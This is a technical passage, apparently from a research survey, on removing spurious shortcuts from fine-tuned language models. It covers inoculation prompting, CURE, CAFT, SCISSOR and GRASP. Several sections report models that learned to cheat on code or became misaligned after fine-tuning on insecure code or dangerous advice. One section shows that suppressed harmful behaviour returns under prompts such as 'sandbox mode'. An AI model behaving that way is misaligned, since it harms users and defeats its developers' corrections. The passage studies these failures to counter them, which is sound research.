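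Restaurant reviews have a similar overlap, because praise for the ambiance is a good reason to expect a high rating but a bare mention of it is not. An instruction that attributes high ratings to ambiance might keep the model from learning how much that praise should count. The reversed test can't detect this, because all of its reviews that mention ambiance have the lower ratings. CeBaB's pairs of edited reviews could reveal it, if removing praise for the ambiance changed the inoculated model's predicted ratings less than it changed people's ratings.

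### Limits of inoculation

Testing instructions on the untrained model doesn't always show which ones will work. In the experiment on cheating code, none of the instructions made Qwen 2 7B cheat before training, probably because it hadn't been trained to follow instructions. Training with some of them still reduced cheating, which the formula doesn't predict when k is 1. Longer training may weaken inoculation. Wichers and colleagues saw signs of this in preliminary runs on cheating code and hostile replies, though they don't report it for the ambiance shortcut. The ambiance instruction seems to do little harm when it is unnecessary. Wichers and colleagues found no significant loss of accuracy when they added it to training data without the ambiance link, so a developer who only suspects a skew could use it as a precaution.

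No study appears to have compared inoculation with rebalancing on the same data. Inoculation takes less work, since the same sentence can be used for every review and nobody has to label the concept in each one. Unlike rebalancing, however, it leaves the training data skewed and tries to control when the model uses the shortcut it learns.

The shortcut can still appear after inoculation. In Wichers and colleagues' tests, inoculation made the model rely less on ambiance under a normal prompt but more when it was instructed to rate ambiance reviews higher. With that instruction, the inoculated model was less accurate on the reversed reviews than a model trained without inoculation and given the same instruction.

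Other behaviours can return under a prompt that merely resembles the training instruction. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) cite research by Dubiński and colleagues from the same year in which harmful behaviour returned this way after inoculation. They found the same weakness in their own variant of inoculation. They first trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents describing a special mode, marked by an invented word, in which an AI may behave badly. They then fine-tuned it on dangerous medical, financial and sports advice, with a prompt placing it in that mode.

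The model gave harmful advice in 21% of its answers to similar questions when the prompt didn't contain the invented word. The rate rose to 51% when the prompt, still without the word, described the model as an assistant "in quarantine mode". It was 43% with "simulation mode" and 38% with "sandbox mode". Before fine-tuning on dangerous advice, the rate was zero with all of these prompts.

O'Brien and colleagues studied harmful advice rather than reviews, and they used a variant of inoculation prompting. In their comparison, plain inoculation prompting reduced harmful advice more than the variant did. For the ambiance shortcut, Wichers and colleagues tested only an explicit request for the bias. An ordinary prompt might also resemble the training instruction, for example by asking the model to consider the ambiance category when it rates a review, but they did not test whether that would bring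 the shortcut back.

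## Countering the shortcut inside the model

Other methods change the vectors that represent a text inside the model, or limit how training can change the model's weights, while leaving the training texts and instructions as they are. If the vectors contain nothing about food, the classifier can't use food as a shortcut. It is hard to remove the concept without damaging the information about sentiment, and hard to check that the concept is gone.

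### How CURE filters out concepts

Kocak and colleagues designed CURE to counter concept-level shortcuts inside models that classify the sentiment of reviews. They freeze a pre-trained model such as RoBERTa, which turns each review into a vector, and add small networks that transform the vector before it reaches the sentiment classifier.

They first train a concept classifier to predict the review's main concept, such as acting or plot, from x. A second network, the content extractor, then learns to change x so that the concept classifier can only guess. If there are K concepts and the classifier gives concept c the probability P(c), the extractor's concept loss is

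L(concept) = Σ P(c) log[P(c) / (1/K)]

The loss is zero when the classifier gives every concept the same probability. With four concepts, it rises to log 4, or about 1.39, when the classifier is certain of one. (The published formula raises 1/K to a power τ, which is supposed to control the strength of this pressure. As printed, τ only adds a constant to the loss, so it can't affect training.)

The extractor could reach zero by turning every review into the same vector, which would also erase the sentiment. To discourage this, Kocak and colleagues train a reversal network to reconstruct x from the extractor's output, and they penalise the extractor when the reconstruction is poor:

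L(extractor) = L(concept) + λ × ‖reconstruction − x‖²

The weight λ sets how much the reconstruction matters. Removing the reversal network lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on Yelp reviews about other concepts from 91.50% to 79.75%, below the 89.25% it reached without CURE.

The last addition, a debiasing module, controls how much of the concept stays. It maps both the original vector and the filtered one into a new space, giving vectors a and b, and learns to bring them closer together:

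L(remove) = max(0, 1 − cos(a, b) − M)

The margin M lies between 0 and 1. If M is 0.2, the loss reaches zero once the cosine similarity of the two vectors is 0.8, so some difference between them can remain. If M is zero, the loss reaches zero only when they point in the same direction. To strengthen a shortcut instead, Kocak and colleagues use max(0, cos(a, b) − M), which pushes the two vectors apart.

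Finally, they train the sentiment classifier on a. They write that the debiasing module also continues to train at this stage, using the ordinary classification loss, but their summary of the algorithm mentions only the classifier. If the module does continue to train and the removal loss no longer applies, it could learn to stop removing the concept, because the concept still predicts the label in the training data.

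### What CURE's shifted test measures

Kocak and colleagues trained models on reviews about the concepts most strongly linked to a label. They tested the models on other reviews about the same concepts, and on a shifted set of reviews about the concepts most weakly linked to a label. The table gives accuracy as a percentage.

| Dataset and model | Plain, same concepts | Plain, shifted | CURE, same concepts | CURE, shifted |
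|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB: DistilBERT | 84.00 | 81.67 | 85.50 | 84.00 |
| IMDB: MPNet | 87.33 | 79.33 | 88.83 | 81.50 |
| IMDB: RoBERTa | 88.50 | 78.83 | 89.67 | 83.50 |
| Yelp: DistilBERT | 94.75 | 89.75 | 95.25 | 92.00 |
| Yelp: MPNet | 92.75 | 89.00 | 95.00 | 90.75 |
| Yelp: RoBERTa | 93.75 | 89.25 | 94.75 | 91.50 |

The plain models lost 5.5 points on average between the two tests, but a shortcut needn't be the cause. A classifier trained on reviews about acting may do worse on reviews about other subjects because it has seen fewer examples of how people praise or criticise them. The shifted reviews may also be harder to classify. A reversed test would avoid both problems.

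In *SCISSOR*, three members of the CURE team (Yang, Prenkaj and Kasneci, 2025) describe a useful control. A classifier trained on balanced data should do about equally well on the skewed and balanced test sets. If it does, the sets are equally difficult, and a drop after skewed training is better evidence of a shortcut. Kocak and colleagues report no such control for CURE.

CURE also raised accuracy on reviews about the same concepts, by an average of 1.3 points, compared with 2.6 on the shifted test. A shortcut should help on data with the same skew, so removing it should lower accuracy there or leave it unchanged. About half of the gain on the shifted test therefore probably has another source. CURE adds about three million weights to the classifier, and training a network of the same size without the concept losses would show how much of the gain comes from the added weights.

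The largest gain, from 78.83% to 83.50% for RoBERTa on IMDB, probably amounts to only 28 more reviews classified correctly. Kocak and colleagues don't state the size of their test sets, but every accuracy in the table corresponds to a whole number of correct answers out of 600 for IMDB and 400 for Yelp, and the F1 scores fit the same totals. If the test sets are that size, CURE classified only seven to nine more reviews correctly per model on Yelp's shifted test, a gain that chance could explain for any one model.

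Because the labels are balanced, the F1 scores also allow a calculation of how many reviews of each kind RoBERTa got right.

| RoBERTa on IMDB | Positive reviews right, of 300 | Negative reviews right, of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, same concepts | 287 | 244 |
| Plain, shifted | 189 | 284 |
| CURE, same concepts | 272 | 266 |
| CURE, shifted | 270 | 231 |

On the shifted test, CURE got 81 more positive reviews right than plain RoBERTa, but 53 more negative ones wrong. Plain RoBERTa leaned heavily towards "negative" on these reviews, while CURE leaned less heavily towards "positive". Adjusting RoBERTa's threshold between "negative" and "positive" might have achieved part of the gain without removing any concept. The skew in the training data doesn't seem to explain the negative lean, because plain DistilBERT and MPNet leaned slightly towards "positive" on the same test.

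### A classifier that can only guess

Even if CURE's accuracy gains were larger, they wouldn't show that it had removed the concept. The extractor only has to lower the accuracy of one concept classifier, which Kocak and colleagues train once at the start. It could do so by shrinking the part of the vector that this classifier relies on by a factor of a thousand. The concept classifier would then perform close to chance, and the reversal network could restore x almost perfectly by multiplying that part by a thousand. Both losses would be near zero, yet all the information about the concept would still be available to the sentiment classifier.

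Kocak and colleagues take the fact that the two losses fell together as a sign that concept and content aren't completely entangled. But hiding the concept in this way would also make both losses fall. Perfect reconstruction would mean that the extractor had removed nothing, since anyone could rebuild x and read the concept from it.

*Topics to Avoid* used a series of adversaries for this reason, but an adversary that keeps training can still miss information. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018) describes a network trained to hide a demographic attribute of a text's author from such an adversary. The adversary's accuracy fell to 49.0%, compared with 50% for guessing. A new classifier with the same design, trained on the same data, then recovered the attribute with 56.0% accuracy, which showed that training had removed only some of the information.

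An extractor that does remove the concept can also remove the sentiment when the two are correlated. Suppose that half of the training reviews mention food, and that 80% of those are positive, compared with 20% of the rest. Sentiment alone is then enough to predict with 80% accuracy whether a review mentions food, so the concept classifier should still reach 80% on a vector that contains the sentiment and nothing about food. Lowering that accuracy to 50% requires hiding the sentiment as well.

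In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove, for a simplified linear case, that a concept classifier may use features of the main task even when the concept's own features suffice for perfect accuracy. This happens if the task features help with the examples closest to the classifier's decision boundary. A method that removes whatever the classifier uses will then damage the main task.

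One study tested concept removal on classifiers that didn't use the concept in the first place, so a good method should have left them unchanged. One method finds the direction in the model's vectors that best predicts the concept, removes it, and repeats. On MNLI, with negation words as the concept, this method eventually reduced the main classifier to guessing at every tested level of correlation between concept and label except zero. Stopping early didn't solve the problem, because in an artificial dataset where sentence length was the concept, a classifier that had ignored length began to use it partway through the removal.

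Adversarial training reduced reliance on negation words in MNLI but didn't eliminate it, and it brought no significant reduction on the other three datasets. Kumar, Tan and Sharma expect any method built on a concept classifier to fail in similar ways. The test without CURE's reversal network showed that the network gives some protection against destroying the sentiment, but it also rewards the extractor for hiding the concept instead of removing it. Training a new concept classifier on CURE's output would be a simple first check for this, but Kocak and colleagues don't report doing so.

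### Removing chosen directions during fine-tuning

In 2025, Casademunt, Juang and colleagues introduced Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning (CAFT), which doesn't train a network to hide the concept. It starts with directions in the model's activations, the vectors that pass from layer to layer, that appear to represent an unwanted concept. At every step of fine-tuning, it removes the part of each activation h that lies along those directions:

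h → h − VVᵀh

The columns of V are the chosen directions, each of length one and at right angles to the others. If h is (3, 2) and the concept lies along the first axis, removing the concept gives (0, 2). The model can't learn to use differences along that axis during fine-tuning because none reach the later layers. After fine-tuning, the model runs without the removal, so it keeps its original ability to represent the concept.

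CAFT has two versions, which find candidate directions differently. One uses principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most. The other uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Ideally, each feature stands for something a person can recognise. In both versions, someone must still decide which candidates represent the unwanted concept.

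Mu and Chen (2026), in *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, use a language model to decide which features to remove. Their task is to predict from a hospital discharge note whether the patient will die within 30 days. Their autoencoder has a dictionary of 8,192 features. For each feature, a language model reads the passages that activate it most strongly and decides whether it is medically relevant. During fine-tuning, they subtract the features judged irrelevant and leave the rest of the activation unchanged, including anything the autoencoder can't represent.

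The features Mu and Chen remove are mostly traces of templates, separators and standard phrases, which are closer to surface features than concepts. A feature for food in restaurant reviews would be harder to judge, because it might also encode praise such as "tasty". They report better predictions than with ordinary fine-tuning, but they tested on notes from the same database they used for training. As with CURE, removing only useful shortcuts should not improve accuracy on such data.

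CAFT doesn't always remove what it targets. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) applied it to models trained on a narrow subject, such as false facts about baking. This kind of training leaves a recognisable bias in the activations. CAFT removed five directions taken from the average difference that training had made to the activations in a middle layer. The bias fell modestly, but a substantial part remained in every model. The models may have learned the same thing through other directions or layers.

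### Finding the direction without labels

Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, object that CAFT requires a developer to know which concept to look for, and that removing a concept from the activations may harm performance on the task if the model legitimately needs that concept. Their method, GRASP, looks for the unwanted direction in the changes that fine-tuning makes to the weights. It then prevents the model from learning to rely more on that direction, without deleting what the model already represents along it.

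Gilligan-Lee and colleagues treat ΔW, LoRA's correction to a weight matrix, as the sum of small pushes from the training examples, and write the push from example i as

gᵢ = αᵢuvᵀ + μ + ξᵢ

The first term is the shortcut. Its matrix uvᵀ moves the layer's output along u when the layer's input points along v. In a food shortcut, v might represent a mention of food and u a positive label. The number αᵢ is the strength of the example's push toward the shortcut. The second term, μ, is the average push from the real task, and ξᵢ is the variation between examples.

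Gilligan-Lee and colleagues make three assumptions. The first is that the shortcut pushes in the same direction in every example. The second is that the task consists of many different skills, so its average push spreads over r directions of about equal strength. The third is that the shortcut pushes much harder than the task. They justify the third by arguing that nothing before fine-tuning would have taught the model the spurious link, so learning it requires a large change.

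Under these assumptions, the shortcut produces the largest single component of ΔW. A standard calculation, the singular value decomposition, splits a matrix into such components and orders them by size. If u₁ and v₁ are the directions of the largest one, the first theorem guarantees that

|u₁·u| × |v₁·v| ≥ 1 − 2‖μ‖/(ᾱ√r) − error

where ᾱ is the average of the αᵢ, ‖μ‖ is the overall size of the task's average push, and the error shrinks as the number of examples grows. A value of 1 means that the method has found the shortcut exactly. If the shortcut pushes five times as hard as the task and the task has 16 directions, the guarantee is 1 − 2 × 0.2/4, or 0.9. If the task pushes twice as hard as the shortcut, the right side is zero and the theorem promises nothing.

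After finding u₁ and v₁ in an ordinary fine-tune, GRASP discards that fine-tune and starts again. This time, it subtracts the component along u₁v₁ᵀ from every push:

g → g − ⟨g, u₁v₁ᵀ⟩u₁v₁ᵀ

The angle brackets measure how much of g lies along u₁v₁ᵀ. A second theorem limits the damage to the task. With 16 equal directions, the subtraction removes at most a quarter of the task's average push.

### Results on code, medicine and politics

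Gilligan-Lee and colleagues first tested GRASP on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, then asked it general questions. The table gives the percentage of coherent answers that were misaligned, and the percentage of programs that were insecure when the model was tested on the training task. A higher number in the last column is better, because the aim is for the model to learn the task without becoming misaligned on other subjects.

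| Method | Misaligned answers | Insecure programs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0 | 93.9 |
| CAFT, principal components | 0.5 | 84.8 |
| CAFT, sparse autoencoder | 2.4 | 87.3 |
| Labelled direction, one pass | 0.6 | 78.8 |
| Labelled direction, two passes | 3.3 | 93.6 |
| GRASP, two passes | 0.0 | 86.2 |
| GRASP, three passes | 0.0 | 92.3 |

GRASP removed the side effect and, after three passes through the data, kept nearly all of the task performance. On the side effect, it differed from the better version of CAFT by only about four answers in 800, so its clearer advantage is on the task. After two passes, however, GRASP scored about as well on the task as CAFT, and the comparison has no CAFT result after three passes.

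The two rows for the labelled direction report results for a method that blocks learning in the same way as GRASP, but takes the direction from answers that a judge had marked as aligned or misaligned. Misalignment returned during the second pass. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues suggest that the model found new directions for the same behaviour. Blocking one direction may therefore not stop the model from learning the link in another way.

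The second experiment used a model with 1.5 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 7,049 conversations containing bad medical advice. GRASP reduced misaligned answers from 2.7% to 0.5%. Removing the same direction from the activations during training, as CAFT does, reduced them only to 1.3%, but that model learned the style of the training data better, scoring 2.85 out of 5 compared with 2.28 for GRASP. The percentages correspond to roughly 20, 4 and 10 misaligned answers, so it is uncertain which method reduces misalignment more.

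The third experiment is closer to the problem of skewed reviews, because real people wrote its texts. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues collected 3,407 Reddit posts about personal finance, 70% of them right-leaning and the rest neutral, and fine-tuned the small model on them. They tested the model on other subjects, such as immigration and gun control. The model's score for right-leaning answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.336 to 0.473 after ordinary fine-tuning, but only to 0.397 with GRASP.

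Fine-tuning with GRASP also produced better financial advice than ordinary fine-tuning, scoring 0.99 out of 5 compared with 0.77. But the model had scored 1.69 before fine-tuning. Both kinds of training made it worse at the task it was meant to learn, so the experiment can't show that GRASP preserves a useful skill.

None of the three experiments tests a concept that correlates with a label, and GRASP's assumptions fit that case less well. Insecure code involves many skills, from database queries to passwords, but sentiment classification may depend largely on one contrast between praise and criticism. That contrast could be the largest component of ΔW, and GRASP would then block the task. A food shortcut would also have to outweigh sentiment for the theorem to apply. In Zhou and colleagues' results for LLaMA 2 on Yelp, deleting every negative food review hardly changed Bias@C.

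GRASP also can't remove associations that a model had before fine-tuning, because it only blocks new learning. For example, Llama 3.1 70B, with no examples in its prompt, found drug use in notes that mention alcohol.

### What each method needs beforehand

Kocak and colleagues call CURE "unsupervised" and say it needs no prior knowledge of shortcuts. Users don't have to specify that food is associated with the label "positive", but every training review needs a concept label, and GPT-4o supplied those labels. GPT-4o assigned one main concept to each review, so a film review that mostly discusses the plot counts as a plot review even if it also praises the music. To check the labels, seven people rated ten labels from each dataset on a five-point scale. The average rating was 4.31 for Yelp and 3.81 for IMDB, and 30% of the IMDB ratings were 3 or lower.

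SCISSOR does not need concept labels. Yang and colleagues group reviews whose vectors are similar and look for clusters in which one label dominates. They then train a small network to separate reviews within such a cluster and to bring together reviews with the same label from different clusters. On Yelp, they report an F1 score 7.3 points higher than the baseline. But one label can also dominate a cluster for a legitimate reason, such as when delighted reviews group together because they express the same opinion. The method cannot distinguish that cluster from one about food.

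| Method | What it needs beforehand | What it treats as spurious |
|---|---|---|
| CURE | the main concept of every training text | all the labelled concepts |
| CAFT | candidate directions and an interpretation of each | the directions that someone selects |
| Mu and Chen's method | a dictionary of features and a description of each | features that a language model judges irrelevant |
| SCISSOR | texts and labels only | clusters in which one label dominates |
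| GRASP | a completed ordinary fine-tune | the largest change that fine-tuning made |

The methods that need less information rely on stronger assumptions about what a shortcut looks like. SCISSOR and GRASP can find a link that nobody thought of, but they can just as easily remove a legitimate one. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues recommend inspecting the direction and judging whether it is worth removing, which requires some of the knowledge the method was meant to do without. With upsampling and inoculation prompting, by contrast, the developer chooses the concept.

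### What a successful removal says about storage

If blocking a single direction eliminated a food shortcut, it would be tempting to conclude that the model had used the concept of food. A large collection of word shortcuts would give the same result. In the notation of GRASP, a rule that predicts "positive" from the word "burger" adds u h(burger)ᵀ to the weights, where h(burger) is the word's vector. A separate rule for "steak" adds u h(steak)ᵀ. Together they make

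u h(burger)ᵀ + u h(steak)ᵀ = u [h(burger) + h(steak)]ᵀ

which is again one output direction and one input direction. The same holds for a hundred dishes, as long as all the rules favour the same label. A single large component in ΔW is therefore just as compatible with a hundred word rules as with one rule about food.

A failed removal is also hard to interpret. *Learning from Negative Examples* (2025) studied a model that had learned to reproduce what its training data warned against. Switching off four features in the finished model had no effect, and the unwanted behaviour still appeared in 88% of cases. Switching off the same features during training reduced the rate to zero. The author concludes that the model had spread the association over many features. But the four features may have mattered more for learning the behaviour than for producing it later, or switching off features during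 training could have disrupted learning in general. Repeating the training with four random features switched off would test the second possibility.

A more informative experiment on reviews would leave some dishes out of the training data and estimate a food direction from those dishes alone. This direction would contain what dishes have in common but nothing specific to "burger" or "steak". After ordinary fine-tuning on skewed reviews, the researcher would remove this direction from the classifier's activations and measure the bias on reviews that mention the training dishes. If the bias disappeared while accuracy on other reviews stayed the same, the shortcut must have depended on what dishes share. Any remaining bias could come from rules about individual words.
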